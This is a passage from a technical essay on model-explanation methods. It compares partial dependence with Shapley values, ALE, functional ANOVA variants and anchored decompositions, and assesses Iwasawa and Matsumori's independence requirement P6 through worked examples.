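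The Shapley value is still not the same as centred PD, since it also includes an equal share of each interaction. The equal shares come from averaging over orders. By P6, which PD meets by construction when the features are independent, v(S) is the sum of the functional ANOVA terms for S and all its subsets. Revealing features one at a time therefore adds the terms one group at a time. The term f_T enters at the moment when the last feature in T becomes known. In a random order, each of the |T| features in the set is equally likely to be that last one, so x1 receives the term in one out of |T| orders. Averaging over all orders gives

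φ_1 = f_1 + Σ f_T/|T|, summing over all sets T that contain x1 and at least one other feature.

A feature's share of the interactions can completely cancel its main effect in its Shapley value. *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* shows this for correlated features with the function x1 + x2 + 2·x1·x2, but it also happens when the features are independent. If both have mean 0 and variance 1, the main effect of x1 is x1 and the interaction term is 2·x1·x2, so the Shapley value of x1 is x1 + x1·x2. At x1 = 1 and x2 = −1, this value is 0, although the centred PD at x1 = 1 is 1.

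As in the running example, the difference disappears if we average the Shapley values of all cases that share a value of x1. Functional ANOVA's interaction terms average zero over each of their features with the others held fixed. With independent features, fixing x1 leaves the distribution of the others unchanged, so every f_T in the sum averages zero:

E[φ_1 | X1 = x1] = f_1(x1) + 0 = PD_1(x1) − PD_∅.

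Tan and colleagues compared PD with curves of averaged Shapley values, which they call gSHAP, in a simulation with ten independent features, each uniform between −1 and 1. They trained a neural network with two hidden layers on 50,000 cases generated from a known formula. The fourth feature, x4, appears in the formula in exp(−2·x4²) and in an interaction with the third feature, |x3|^(2|x4|). Averaging the interaction over x3 gives 1/(2|x4| + 1), which has a sharp peak at zero. In theory, both curves for x4 should therefore show the sum of exp(−2·x4²) and 1/(2|x4| + 1).

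The curves looked more like the sum than like the first function alone. PD and gSHAP curves had similar shapes for the other features too, though the gSHAP curves were rougher, partly because each point averages fewer cases. The interaction between the first two features, x1·x2, averages zero and did not appear in either method's curves.

### Generalized functional ANOVA

Generalized functional ANOVA defines its terms by conditions instead of averages. The terms must add up to f, and each term must be uncorrelated with every function of only some of its features. For example, an interaction between x1 and x2 must be uncorrelated with every function of x1 alone or x2 alone. Every term except the constant must also average zero. Ferrere and colleagues restate the known result that exactly one decomposition meets these conditions when the features range over a box and their joint density stays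 between two positive bounds.

That uniqueness gives a short proof that the method agrees with functional ANOVA when features are independent. For any classical term f_S and any function g of only some of the features in S, at least one feature in S does not appear in g. Averaging f_S·g over that feature first gives zero, because f_S averages to zero over each of its features. The classical terms therefore meet the generalized condition, and no other decomposition does.

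This proof does not show how to compute the terms when features are dependent. Ferrere and colleagues address this for continuous features by giving a set of building blocks, or basis, for each term. They start with the Legendre polynomials, a sequence on the interval from −1 to 1 that begins with a constant, a straight line and a parabola. All of them except the constant integrate to zero over the interval. For a set S, each building block is a product of non-constant Legendre polynomials, one for each feature in S, divided by the joint density of those features.

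Dividing by the density makes the condition hold for any density. Averaging over cases means weighting by the density, which cancels the divisor. So to check the correlation with a function g of fewer features, we integrate the product of the polynomials and g without the density. At least one polynomial belongs to a feature that g does not contain, and its integral is zero, so the whole integral is zero.

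When features are independent, the joint density is a product of separate densities, and each building block splits into a product of one-feature functions, all with mean zero. Two blocks for different sets of features are uncorrelated, because some feature belongs to only one of the sets and averaging over that feature gives zero. Ferrere and colleagues use this to prove that their construction returns the classical decomposition. They also point out that for independent uniform features the building blocks are products of Legendre polynomials, up to scale. In the running example, once the interval is shifted and stretched to fit these polynomials, each term needs only one block: the constant polynomial for the constant, a straight line for each main effect, and the product of two lines for the interaction.

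### Maximum interpretation decomposition

Maximum interpretation decomposition finds the terms with up to m features whose sum is closest to f in mean squared difference. The term for all d features is the remainder, and any terms with more than m but fewer than d features are zero. Asashiba and colleagues also require each term with up to m features to be strictly centred, which means that it averages zero among cases with the same values for any subset of its features that leaves out at least one.

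Suppose the features are independent. Let F_m be the sum of the functional ANOVA terms with up to m features, and let G be any other sum of functions of up to m features. The error f − F_m consists of functional ANOVA terms with more than m features. Each of these contains a feature that is missing from any given part of G, so it is uncorrelated with that part. The squared error of G therefore splits in two:

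E[(f − G)²] = E[(f − F_m)²] + E[(F_m − G)²].

The first part does not depend on G, and the second is zero only if G equals F_m, so F_m is the best approximation. Strict centring then determines how to divide F_m into terms, because under independence only the functional ANOVA terms are strictly centred.

The terms with up to m features therefore match functional ANOVA, and P6 holds for those sets. The term for all d features generally differs because it contains every interaction that the method left out. For sets of intermediate size, P6 fails unless the omitted interactions are zero. If m is d − 1, nothing is left out and the whole decomposition is correct. For example, with two features and m = 1, the method gives x1·x2 the usual main effects and puts the interaction in the top term.

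Asashiba and colleagues report the share of f's variance that the smaller terms miss, which they call the uninterpreted variation ratio. For the running example with m = 1, the ratio is one seventh, the interaction's share of the variance. They also tested the method on a neural network trained on 2,000 simulated cases with ten independent features. With m = 2, the method sets all 967 terms with three to nine features to zero. The ratio was 0.1% on the training data and 0.5% on new cases, so the misplaced interactions could hardly have mattered. This was an easy case because the formula that generated the data contained no interactions of more than two features.

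With m = 1, the method solves the same problem as Tan and colleagues' distilled additive explanation, a sum of one-feature functions trained to imitate the model with the smallest squared error. By the argument above, its curves should match centred PD when the features are independent. In a simulation with independent features and no interactions, Tan and colleagues measured how well each kind of explanation predicted the original outcomes. Distillation and PD both had a typical error of 0.12 for the larger network and 0.46 for a much smaller one.

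### How much independence each result needs

P6 applies only when all the features are mutually independent, but several of the results for a single feature hold under weaker assumptions. For example, in a trial that randomly assigns drug doses to patients whose age, weight and blood pressure depend on one another, the dose is independent of the other three features taken together, but the four features are not mutually independent. P6 therefore doesn't apply, but most of the methods still agree about the dose.

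| Curve for x1 | Condition that guarantees agreement with centred PD |
|---|---|
| Conditional-mean curve, centred | X1 independent of the rest |
| ALE curve | X1 independent of the rest |
| Main effect in generalized functional ANOVA | X1 independent of the rest |
| Main effect in maximum interpretation decomposition | X1 independent of the rest |
| Average of conditional Shapley values | X1 independent of the rest |
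| Average of marginal Shapley values | All features mutually independent |

The first two rows follow from the derivations above, which only ever used the independence of X1 from X_rest.

For generalized functional ANOVA, we can average every term over the cases with X1 = x1. An interaction that contains x1 averages to zero because it is uncorrelated with every function of x1. A term that does not contain x1 keeps its overall average of zero because X1 is independent of the features in that term. Only the constant and the main effect of x1 remain, so their sum is the conditional mean, which is PD_1(x1). The same reasoning works for maximum interpretation decomposition, because the error of the best approximation also averages to zero at each value of x1.

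The last two rows may look surprising because the marginal Shapley value is the one based on PD. In the conditional version, revealing x1 after the features in S changes the expected prediction from E[f | X_S = x_S] to E[f | X1 = x1, X_S = x_S]. Over all cases with X1 = x1, the expectation before x1 is revealed averages to the mean prediction, and the expectation afterwards averages to PD_1(x1). Revealing x1 therefore contributes the centred PD on average, whatever the order of the features and however the remaining features depend on one another.

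The marginal version breaks the dependence among the other features. Take f = x1·x2·x3 again, with all means zero, X3 independent of the other two, and X1·X2 averaging 1. The PD of x3 is x3. Revealing x3 first adds x3. Revealing it second adds nothing, since the PDs of {1, 3} and {2, 3} are both zero. Revealing it last adds x1·x2·x3, which averages to x3 over X1 and X2. Each position occurs in a third of the orders, so the average marginal Shapley value is 2·x3/3, while the conditional version gives x3, the same as the PD.

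A feature's Shapley value can also differ between the marginal and conditional versions when that feature is independent of the rest but the others depend on each other. Suppose f = x1·x2, all the features have mean zero, and a third feature is an exact copy of x2. In the marginal version, x1 adds the product only if x2 comes before it, which happens in half of the orders, so x1 receives half of the product. In the conditional version, the copy also reveals x2, so x1 adds the product if either x2 or the copy comes before it. This happens in two thirds of the orders, so x1 receives two thirds of the product.

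The methods other than Shapley values agree on the interaction between x1 and x2 if X1, X2 and the group of remaining features are mutually independent, even if the features within that group depend on one another. Agreement on the terms for every set of features requires all the features to be mutually independent. Guaranteeing agreement on every one-feature curve for any f requires the same, because features that are each independent of all the others taken together are mutually independent.

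The curves can differ even when X1 is independent of each other feature separately. In the earlier coin-toss example, every pair of features is independent, yet the first feature's conditional-mean curve is 0 and its PD is 1/2.

### Methods that do not reduce to partial dependence

Independence can only make two averages equal. It has no effect on methods that do not average over the other features.

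Individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves can differ from the partial dependence (PD) curve even when features are independent. For the model x1·x2, each row's curve is a line in x1 with slope equal to that row's value of x2. Centring the lines removes the differences in their starting heights but not in their slopes. Centred ICE curves all match the centred PD curve only if x1 takes part in no interaction. Apley therefore groups ICE plots with displays of interactions, since a main effect is by definition a single aggregated curve.

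A gradient at a point is the slope of f for one case. In the running example, the slope in the x1 direction is that case's value of x2, while the slope of PD is 1/2. ALE averages the slopes of individual cases and then adds up the averages, and both steps are necessary to get PD.

A common variant multiplies each slope by the feature's value, and averaging alone is not enough to make it recover the correct effect. For f = x1², the slope is 2·x1, so the variant gives 2·x1². The correct effect is x1² up to a constant, so the variant doubles it. Dependence between features cannot cause this error, because the model has only one feature. Tan and colleagues include this variant among the additive explanations they compare.

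Shapley values with a single baseline replace the unknown features with fixed values, such as zeros or the means, instead of averaging over them. For the case x1 = 0.6 and x2 = 0.9 with a baseline of zero, the prediction is zero until both features are known. Each feature therefore receives half of 0.54, or 0.27, compared with marginal Shapley values of 0.07 and 0.22. Averaging the x1 values over cases with the same x1 gives x1/4, which is half as steep as PD. Integrated gradients, which add up slopes along a straight line from a baseline to the case, also give 0.27 to each feature here.

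Fumagalli and colleagues identify an exception: the baseline version agrees with the marginal and conditional ones when the features are independent, the baseline is their mean, and f is multilinear. A multilinear function is a straight line in each feature when the others are fixed, so it is a sum of products, with no feature repeated within a product. When the features are independent, the average of each product is the product of the averages, so plugging in the means gives the same number as averaging f. The function x1·x2 is multilinear, and with the baseline (1/2, 1/2) the scores are again 0.07 and 0.22.

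A small change to the function can break the agreement. For f = x1·x2², the average of x2² is 1/3, so the PD of x1 is x1/3. Setting x2 to its mean of 1/2 instead gives x1/4.

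## The decompositions the requirement is meant to exclude

P6 is worth having only if it rules out methods that the other five requirements let through. Iwasawa and Matsumori give one example of what they want it to exclude. To find the term for a set of features J, the method sets every other feature to 0 and centres the result:

f_J(x_J) = f(x_J, 0) − E[f(X_J, 0)].

Iwasawa and Matsumori wrote in the February 2024 version of the paper that decompositions like this "do not seem to make much sense", and changed this to "senseless" in the April revision.

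### Checking the formula by hand

For example, f = x1 + x2 has a mean prediction of 1 when both features are uniform between 0 and 1. For each feature, setting the other to 0 and centring gives the correct main effect, x1 − 1/2 for x1 and x2 − 1/2 for x2. For the pair, there are no other features to set to 0, so the formula returns the whole function minus its mean, x1 + x2 − 1. But f has no interaction, so P2 requires the pair term to be zero.

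The terms don't add up to the prediction either, which violates P3. At x1 = 0.6 and x2 = 0.9 the prediction is 1.5, but the constant is 1, the main effects are 0.1 and 0.4, and the pair term is 0.5, for a total of 2. The formula counts each main effect twice, once by itself and once inside the pair term. With ten features it would count each one 512 times, once for every set that contains the feature.

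So P2 and P3 already exclude the formula as Iwasawa and Matsumori print it, and P6 is not needed. The formula lacks a step that subtracts the lower-order terms. This is probably an oversight, since the general construction in the same paper includes that step, but the omission appears in both versions.

P2 and P3 also exclude some cruder methods. As Iwasawa and Matsumori point out, an analyst can choose the smaller terms in any way and make everything add up to f by defining the term for the full set of features as whatever is left over. In the extreme case, every term is zero except the constant and the top one. The function x1 + x2 then has no main effects and an "interaction" of x1 + x2 − 1. P2 excludes this method because x1 + x2 has no joint part. P3 excludes it because the constant and the main effect of x1 must rebuild the function x1, and under this method they add up to 1/2. P4 and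 P5 do not exclude it, because extracting the top term a second time returns it unchanged and no other operator extracts anything from it.

### The anchored decomposition

Adding the missing subtraction to the formula gives a method that really does need P6 to exclude it. The anchored decomposition picks a reference value for every feature. Together these values form the reference point, or anchor, which we can write as r = (r1, r2) for two features. The terms are

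- constant: f(r1, r2)
- main effect of x1: f(x1, r2) − f(r1, r2)
- main effect of x2: f(r1, x2) − f(r1, r2)
- interaction: f(x1, x2) − f(x1, r2) − f(r1, x2) + f(r1, r2).

This follows the PD recipe but fixes the other features at r instead of averaging over them. In *Approximation Errors in Truncated Dimensional Decompositions*, Rahman (2013) states the property that characterises it: a term is zero whenever one of its own features is at its reference value.

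The constant here is the prediction at the anchor, whereas P1 requires the mean prediction. Replacing the constant with the mean and centring every other term fixes this without changing any slopes, and the centred version meets P1 to P5. Fixing the other features cannot create a joint part, and it does not change a function that ignores those features, so it meets the two conditions of Iwasawa and Matsumori's theorem. For x1 + x2 with an anchor at 0, the interaction is now x1 + x2 − x1 − x2 + 0 = 0, as it should be.

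Iwasawa and Matsumori propose this same method later in the paper, calling it RP-based decomposition. They set the other features to representative values, such as their means, medians or modes, instead of the 0 used in the earlier formula. They suggest that this can reveal things that averaging would hide, and they offer it as an example of what becomes possible without P6, which they say might be too stringent. They therefore use anchored decompositions both as a reason to have P6 and as a reason to consider dropping it.

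Every method that meets P1 to P3 handles additive models correctly, so the position of the anchor matters only when features interact. For x1·x2, with x1 and x2 again independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the centred main effects are r2·(x1 − 1/2) and r1·(x2 − 1/2), so the slope of x1 is the reference value of x2. The table uses the same reference value for both features, and the constant is 1/4 in every row. The last column gives the share of the variance of f that the constant and main effects explain, which is one minus the ratio of their mean squared error to the variance.

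| Anchor | Main effect of x1 | Main effect of x2 | Interaction | Share explained without the interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | x1·x2 − 1/4 | 0 |
| 1/4 | (x1 − 1/2)/4 | (x2 − 1/2)/4 | (x1 − 1/4)(x2 − 1/4) − 1/16 | 9/14 |
| 1/2 | (x1 − 1/2)/2 | (x2 − 1/2)/2 | (x1 − 1/2)(x2 − 1/2) | 6/7 |
| 1 | x1 − 1/2 | x2 − 1/2 | (x1 − 1)(x2 − 1) − 1/4 | 0 |

With the anchor at 0, both main effects vanish, because fixing either feature at 0 makes the product 0 whatever the other feature is. With the anchor at 1, the main effects are twice as steep as those of PD, and they overshoot. At x1 = x2 = 0, where the prediction is 0, the constant and main effects add up to −3/4, while the mean alone misses by only 1/4. Over the whole square, adding the main effects improves on the mean in some places and does worse in others, and the net gain is exactly zero.

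With an anchor of −1, which is outside the features' range, the main effect of x1 has the wrong sign, and the mean squared error is nearly eight times that of the mean alone. P1 to P5 also permit this decomposition.

The row for 1/2 agrees with PD because 1/2 is the mean of x2 and x1·x2 is linear in x2. For x1·x2², the same anchor gives x1 a slope of 1/4, where PD gives 1/3. Moving the reference value of x2 to about 0.577, the square root of 1/3, would match PD for this function but not for x1·x2, whose slope would become 0.577 instead of 1/2. To match PD for both functions, r2 would have to equal the mean of X2 and r2² would have to equal the mean of X2², which is possible only if X2 does not vary. Therefore, no fixed anchor can satisfy P6 for every function.

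With a sensible anchor, the fit can still be only slightly worse than under PD. For x1·x2², the constant and main effects explain 81% of the variance under PD and 79% with the anchor at 1/2.

### Zero depends on the units

Setting features to 0 causes a problem that some other anchors avoid. Suppose a model predicts bicycle rentals as 20·t·s, where t is the temperature in degrees Celsius and s is the share of the day that is sunny. Temperature and sunshine are independent, and the average temperature is 15 degrees. When t is 0, the prediction is 0 for any amount of sunshine, so the anchored method assigns sunshine no main effect.

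If we record the temperature in kelvins instead, the model becomes 20·(k − 273.15)·s and makes the same prediction for every day. But setting k to 0 gives −5,463·s, so sunshine now appears to be very bad for the hire scheme. Setting the temperature to 0 in degrees Fahrenheit gives about −356·s. The PD of sunshine is 300·s on all three scales, because converting the units of every recorded temperature doesn't change the average prediction.

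No day has ever had a temperature of 0 kelvins, so the model's prediction there is meaningless. A random forest would treat absolute zero like the coldest days in its training data, so the "main effect" of sunshine would be its effect on very cold days. Categorical features have a similar problem. If the seasons are coded 1 to 4, no season has the code 0, and if they are coded 0 to 3, the anchor is whichever season is listed first.

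The conversion does not change an anchor that the analyst describes as "a day at 15 degrees", or one set at the average day. Other transformations can change the result of anchoring at the mean, though. If someone stores z = x2² instead of x2, then x1·x2² becomes x1·z. The mean of z is 1/3, so anchoring there gives x1 a slope of 1/3, whereas anchoring at the mean of x2 gave 1/4. Anchoring at the median gives a slope of 1/4 either way, because the median of z is the square of the median of x2. PD gives 1/3 both times.

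### Polynomial decompositions

Iwasawa and Matsumori describe two decompositions for polynomials, both of which meet P1 to P5 but not P6 in general. Both are anchored decompositions in a different notation.

The simpler decomposition is the earlier method that sorts products by the features in them. Setting the features outside J to 0 deletes every product that contains any of them. Subtracting the lower-order terms deletes the products that leave out some feature in J. The remaining products contain all the features in J and no others, so the method is the anchored decomposition at 0. This is why it gave x1·x2 no main effects.

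The other method first rewrites the polynomial in terms of each feature's distance from its mean, and then assigns the products in the same way. By the same argument, it is the anchored decomposition at the mean. For x1·x2², let u = x1 − 1/2 and v = x2 − 1/2. Multiplying out gives

x1·x2² = 1/8 + u/4 + (v/2 + v²/2) + (u·v + u·v²).

The anchored method gives x1 a main effect of u/4 and assigns the product u·v² to the interaction because it contains both features. But v² has an average of 1/12, so on average u·v² adds u/12 to the effect of x1. PD moves this part into the main effect, which becomes u/4 + u/12 = u/3. The components add up to the same function under both methods.

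Fumagalli and colleagues prove a version of this for functions that equal their Taylor series, which are in effect polynomials with infinitely many terms. If we expand f around the anchor and group the Taylor terms by the features they contain, each group sums to one term of the anchored decomposition.

Someone who reports the coefficient β1 as the effect of x1 in the regression model β1·x1 + β2·x2 + β12·x1·x2 is using an anchored decomposition at 0. For a general anchor, Fumagalli and colleagues give the slope of x1 as β1 + β12·r2, where r2 is the reference value of x2. With β1 = 1 and β12 = −2, the slope is 1 when r2 = 0 and −1 when r2 = 1. If x2 averages 1/2, the PD of x1 is flat. Each anchored slope is correct for cases where x2 equals the reference value, but someone who saw only one slope, without its reference value, would badly misjudge the model.

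### Why people use reference points

Anchored decompositions are common tools in numerical analysis. Rahman lists several names for them from different fields, including cut-HDMR (high-dimensional model representation) and anchored ANOVA. Ba describes the anchored decomposition and functional ANOVA as the two typical techniques for writing a function as a sum of a few simple terms in *Sparse additive function decompositions facing basis transforms*.

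Both also belong to a general family of decompositions, and Kuo and colleagues proved that every member of it is minimal in a particular sense: if f can be written without a term that involves a given group of variables together, then the decomposition has no term for that group or for any larger set that contains it. So although an anchored decomposition may attribute too much to an interaction, it never includes one where f has none.

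Anchoring also makes the terms of a decomposition unique, just as averaging does. For any set J, fixing the other features at r makes every term vanish except those for J and its subsets. This leaves one equation for each set, and we can solve them in order, starting with the smallest set. Uniqueness matters in practice because, according to *Tensor Product Neural Networks for Functional ANOVA Model*, neural networks that estimate the terms of a decomposition are highly unstable when those terms are not unique.

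The anchored version is attractive mainly because it takes less computation. Gao and Hesthaven (2010) explain in *On ANOVA expansions and strategies for choosing the anchor point* that it needs no integrals, whereas functional ANOVA needs high-dimensional ones that take a lot of computation. Suppose we want the interaction for each of the 45 pairs of ten features, on an 11 by 11 grid. The anchored method needs one prediction per grid point, or 5,445 in total. PD with 300 rows of data needs 300 per point, or about 1.6 million. If f is an engineering simulation that takes a minute to run, the anchored method takes about four days and PD takes about three years.

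This argument is weaker in machine learning, because evaluating a trained prediction function usually takes a fraction of a second. Numerical analysts also use the terms for a different purpose. They drop the high-order terms to approximate f with less computation, and they don't need to read the individual curves.

The choice of anchor is a problem even for approximation. Gao and Hesthaven warn that accuracy is sensitive to where the anchor is, and Gunzburger and Labovsky, in *An Efficient and Accurate Numerical Method for High-Dimensional Stochastic Partial Differential Equations*, add that a good anchor is hard to choose in advance. Rahman finds that if we keep only the terms with up to S features and pick the anchor at random, the expected error is at least 2^(S+1) times that of functional ANOVA, which is at least 4 times for main effects alone (S = 1).

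With two independent features we can see where the 4 comes from. Let g be the interaction term of functional ANOVA. In the anchored interaction term, the constants and main effects cancel, leaving

g(x1, x2) − g(x1, r2) − g(r1, x2) + g(r1, r2).

This is the error from dropping the anchored interaction. If the anchor comes from the same distribution as the data, each of the four pieces has the same variance as g. The pieces are also uncorrelated, because g averages zero over either feature with the other held fixed. The expected squared error is therefore four times the variance of g, while functional ANOVA's is equal to the variance of g. In the running example, these are 4/144 and 1/144. Centring the terms to satisfy P1 removes the last of the four pieces and lowers the multiple to three.

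An anchored approximation can be accurate near its anchor even if its average error over the whole range is large. In the uncentred version for x1·x2 with the anchor at 0, the constant and main effects are all zero, so the error is x1·x2, which is below 0.01 when both features are below 0.1. The PD terms are much less accurate in that corner. At x1 = x2 = 0, where the true value is 0, they sum to 1/4 − 1/4 − 1/4 = −1/4. An analyst who mainly cares about cases near a normal operating point has a good reason to anchor there. That analyst should also ignore P1, because centring replaces the correct constant of 0 with the mean, 1/4, and loses the accuracy near the anchor.

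### Comparing one case with another

Explanations of single predictions often use reference points. Gevaert and Saeys (2024) survey such methods in *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* and list several that remove a feature by replacing it with a fixed baseline value. One is occlusion, which typically greys out a patch of an image to see how much the prediction changes. Gevaert and Saeys also prove that every additive decomposition corresponds to some way of removing features from a function. In these terms, the anchored decomposition removes a feature by setting it to its reference value, whereas PD lets it vary as it does in the data.

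Baseline Shapley values divide each uncentred anchored term equally among its features. In the running example, we can explain the case x1 = 0.6, x2 = 0.9 against the baseline x1 = x2 = 1, where the prediction is highest. Lowering x1 alone from 1 to 0.6 changes the prediction by −0.4, and lowering x2 alone from 1 to 0.9 changes it by −0.1. The interaction is 0.54 − 0.6 − 0.9 + 1 = 0.04, and each feature gets half of it. The scores are therefore −0.38 for x1 and −0.08 for x2, which add up to the whole drop in the prediction from 1 to 0.54.

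These scores explain why this case gets a lower prediction than the best possible one. The scores based on PD for the same case, 0.07 and 0.22, are both positive because they explain why the prediction is above average. Neither pair is a mistaken version of the other. Someone who wants to know why the bicycle model predicted fewer rentals for Tuesday than for Monday needs Monday as the reference point, not an average over the whole year.

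A reference point can also describe actual cases better than an average does. Suppose x2 is +1 for 60% of cases and −1 for the other 40%, and f is x1·x2. The PD of x1 has a slope of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, which is not the slope for any case. Anchoring at the most common value of x2 gives a slope of 1, which is right for the 60% and has the wrong sign for the other 40%. This is probably the kind of case Iwasawa and Matsumori mean when they say averaging can hide something. However, a single anchored curve leaves out the minority, while a plot with one curve for each value of x2 would show both groups.

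An anchored slope also stays the same when the population changes. In the running example, stretching the range of x2 doubles the PD slope of x1, but the anchored slope stays at 1/2 when the reference value for x2 is fixed at 1/2. Whether this is an advantage depends on whether the analyst is studying the model or its use in a particular population.

However, an analyst has to choose the reference point, and the choice can determine the conclusion. In the example with slope 1 − 2·r2, the analyst could make x1 look helpful, harmful or irrelevant by picking r2. PD gives the analyst less freedom, although they still decide which data to average over. A combination of typical values may also be untypical, and Iwasawa and Matsumori acknowledge that there may be no actual case with the representative value of every feature. This matters little if the features are independent.

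They also suggest using different kinds of operator for different terms, such as ALE for the main effects and a reference point for the interactions. This hybrid meets P1 to P5. When the features are independent, its main effects match PD because ALE's do, so it can violate P6 only for sets of two or more features, and an analyst who reads only the main effects would not see the violation. For example, take x1·x2·x3² with all three features independent and uniform between 0 and 1. With x3 fixed at 1/2, the hybrid's interaction between x1 and x2 is (1/4)(x1 − 1/2)(x2 − 1/2), while PD gives (1/3)(x1 − 1/2)(x2 − 1/2).

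### Averaging over reference points

PD is itself an average of anchored decompositions. For a set J, the uncentred anchored term is

Σ (−1)^(|J| − |J'|) · f(x_J', r_rest), summing over all subsets J' of J,

where r_rest contains the reference values of the features outside J'. Now choose the reference point at random from the distribution of the data and average the term. Each f(x_J', r_rest) becomes E[f(x_J', X_rest)], which is the partial dependence on J'. The result is the alternating sum of partial dependences that P6 requires when the features are independent.

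In the running example, the uncentred main effect of x1 is r2·(x1 − r1), which averages to x1/2 − 1/4 over r1 and r2. The interaction (x1 − r1)(x2 − r2) averages to (x1 − 1/2)(x2 − 1/2). Baseline Shapley values averaged over random baselines equal the Shapley values based on PD, because Shapley values are sums of shares of these terms. For x1 = 0.6 and x2 = 0.9, the value for x1 is 0.05 + 0.02 = 0.07.

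The usual PD estimate computes this average using each row of the data as an anchor. An anchored curve for x1 is the individual conditional expectation curve of the reference case, shifted by a constant. So if the aim is to describe the general effect of x1, choosing one anchor at random means estimating PD from a single row.

With two independent features and n random anchors, the expected squared error of the averaged constant and main effects is 1 + 3/n times that of functional ANOVA. The multiple is 4 for one anchor, 1.3 for ten and 1.01 for three hundred. Ten anchors would therefore remove most of the error with a thirtieth of the computation needed for three hundred rows.

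Rahman derives both decompositions from one formula that takes a weighted average over the other features. Weighting by the features' own distribution gives functional ANOVA, and putting all the weight on one point gives the anchored decomposition. Statisticians call a distribution with all its probability on one point degenerate, so the word fits anchored decompositions in that technical sense.

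This also shows that P6 excludes more than anchors. Suppose a hospital explains a risk model by averaging over the national population instead of its own patients, which is a reasonable choice. If it treats the features as independent and centres the terms on its own patients, its method meets P1 to P5. But if the two populations have different means for x2, the method's slope for x1 in the function x1·x2 differs from the one P6 requires.

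It is fair to call it "senseless" to set temperature to 0 just because the column is in kelvins, since the result then depends on a convention unrelated to the model or the data. But the word doesn't fit anchored decompositions in general. If someone chooses a reference point for a reason and reports it with the result, the decomposition gives a correct answer to a definite question. P6 excludes both kinds, because it rejects any method that doesn't average over the features' own distribution. A weaker rule, that a change of units must not change the effects, would exclude the anchor at 0 and still allow one at the median.

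## Reasons for taking partial dependence as the standard

P6 excludes some methods that give correct answers to sensible questions, so preferring averages taken over the features' own distribution needs justification. The three main arguments are that, when the features are independent, PD curves add up to the closest additive summary of the model, the terms built from PD divide the model's variance without overlap, and both sides of a long dispute about averaging already accept PD as the answer.

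### The closest additive summary

Someone who has one curve per feature can predict the model's output for a case by reading each centred curve at the case's feature value and adding the readings to the mean prediction. In the running example, f = x1·x2 with the features independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the centred PD curves give 0.05 at x1 = 0.6 and 0.20 at x2 = 0.9. Adding the mean of 0.25 gives 0.50, close to the model's 0.54.

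Selbæk and Hammer judge explanations by how well such sums reproduce a model. They prove that if the features are mutually independent, no additive function has a smaller mean squared error than the mean prediction plus the centred PD curves. They describe this result as already known. An argument for P6 can start from it:

1. People read one-feature curves as parts of a sum.
2. The best curves are the ones whose sum has the smallest mean squared difference from f.
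3. If the features are independent, those are the centred PD curves and no others.
4. Therefore, if the features are independent, a method's main effects should be the centred PD curves.

To prove step 3, let c_j(x_j) = PD_j(x_j) − PD_∅ be the centred curve of feature j, let F be the mean prediction plus all the centred curves, and let r = f − F be the error. Now average r over the cases with X_j = x_j. Because X_j is independent of the other features, f averages PD_j(x_j) in these cases, and every centred curve except c_j still averages zero. This leaves

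E[r | X_j = x_j] = PD_j(x_j) − PD_∅ − c_j(x_j) = 0.

The error averages zero at every value of every feature, so it is uncorrelated with every one-feature function. If a is any other additive function, then F − a is a sum of one-feature functions, and the squared error of a splits into two parts:

E[(f − a)²] = E[r²] + E[(F − a)²].

The second part is zero only if a equals F. Averaging F at a fixed value of x_j gives PD_j(x_j), so no other set of centred curves has the same sum. This is the one-feature case of the result for maximum interpretation decomposition, but the proof here doesn't rely on functional ANOVA.

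In the running example, the curves explain six sevenths of the variance (6/144 out of 7/144). Selbæk and Hammer point out that no additive description could capture the remainder, so it is not a fault of PD. Replacing the model with its best additive approximation would lose the same seventh, whereas the original model can still use the interaction to make predictions.

It also follows that rescaling the PD curves cannot reduce the squared error. In the running example, multiplying both curves by α gives an error of 1/144 + (1 − α)²·6/144. An analyst who thinks the curves look too flat and doubles them raises the error from 1/144 to 7/144, the same error as predicting the mean for every case.

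The argument so far supports P6 only for single features. It extends to larger sets if we consider someone who must predict f from the features in J alone. The guess with the lowest mean squared error is the average of f over cases that share those feature values, which equals PD_J when the features are independent. P6 therefore requires the terms for J and its subsets to sum to this best guess. In the running example, someone who knows only that x1 = 0.6 would add the constant and the main effect of x1 and predict 0.30.

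*Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* uses this property to remove bias from a model. To stop a model from using gender, an analyst drops every term that contains gender, which leaves the prediction averaged over gender. If gender is independent of all the other features taken together, the remaining terms can't serve as proxies for gender.

Step 2 is the weak point, because squared error is only one possible measure of error. In the earlier example, f is x1·x2, and x2 is +1 for 60% of cases and −1 for the rest. If x1 is independent of x2 and spread symmetrically around zero, the best additive summary in squared error is 0.2·x1, the sum of the PD curves. The best in absolute error is x1, which is exactly right for the 60% of cases where x2 is +1. At each x1, its mean absolute error is 0.8·|x1|, compared with 0.96·|x1| for the PD summary. An analyst who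 prefers a summary that is exactly right for most cases, even if its errors are larger for the rest, has a reason to reject PD here.

Anyone who accepts the rest of Iwasawa and Matsumori's framework has a reason to choose squared error over absolute error. The framework requires a method to be linear. Minimising squared error meets this requirement because it leads to means, which add up, whereas minimising absolute error leads to medians, which do not. For example, if one model outputs 0, 0 and 1 on three equally likely cases and another outputs 0, 1 and 0, both medians are 0, but the median of their sum is 1. A weighted squared error also gives a linear method, but giving some cases more weight amounts to averaging over a different distribution.

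### The scale of the output

The closest additive summary also depends on which output we summarise. Many classifiers add up evidence and then convert the total t to a probability with the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−t)). The total t is the log-odds, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "yes" to the probability of "no".

Suppose f = sigmoid(x1 + x2), where x2 is 2 or −2 with equal probability and is independent of x1. In log-odds, the model is x1 + x2, so moving x1 from 0 to 2 always adds 2. The resulting change in probability depends on x2.

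| x2 | Probability at x1 = 0 | Probability at x1 = 2 | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.10 |
| −2 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Average (PD) | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.24 |

Converting the averages 0.50 and 0.74 to log-odds gives 0 and 1.05. The difference of 1.05 is only about half the real effect of x1 on the log-odds, even though that effect is the same for everyone. The probability scale also creates an interaction. If x1 is equally likely to be 0 or 2, the interaction accounts for about 4% of the variance of the probability but none of the variance of the log-odds.

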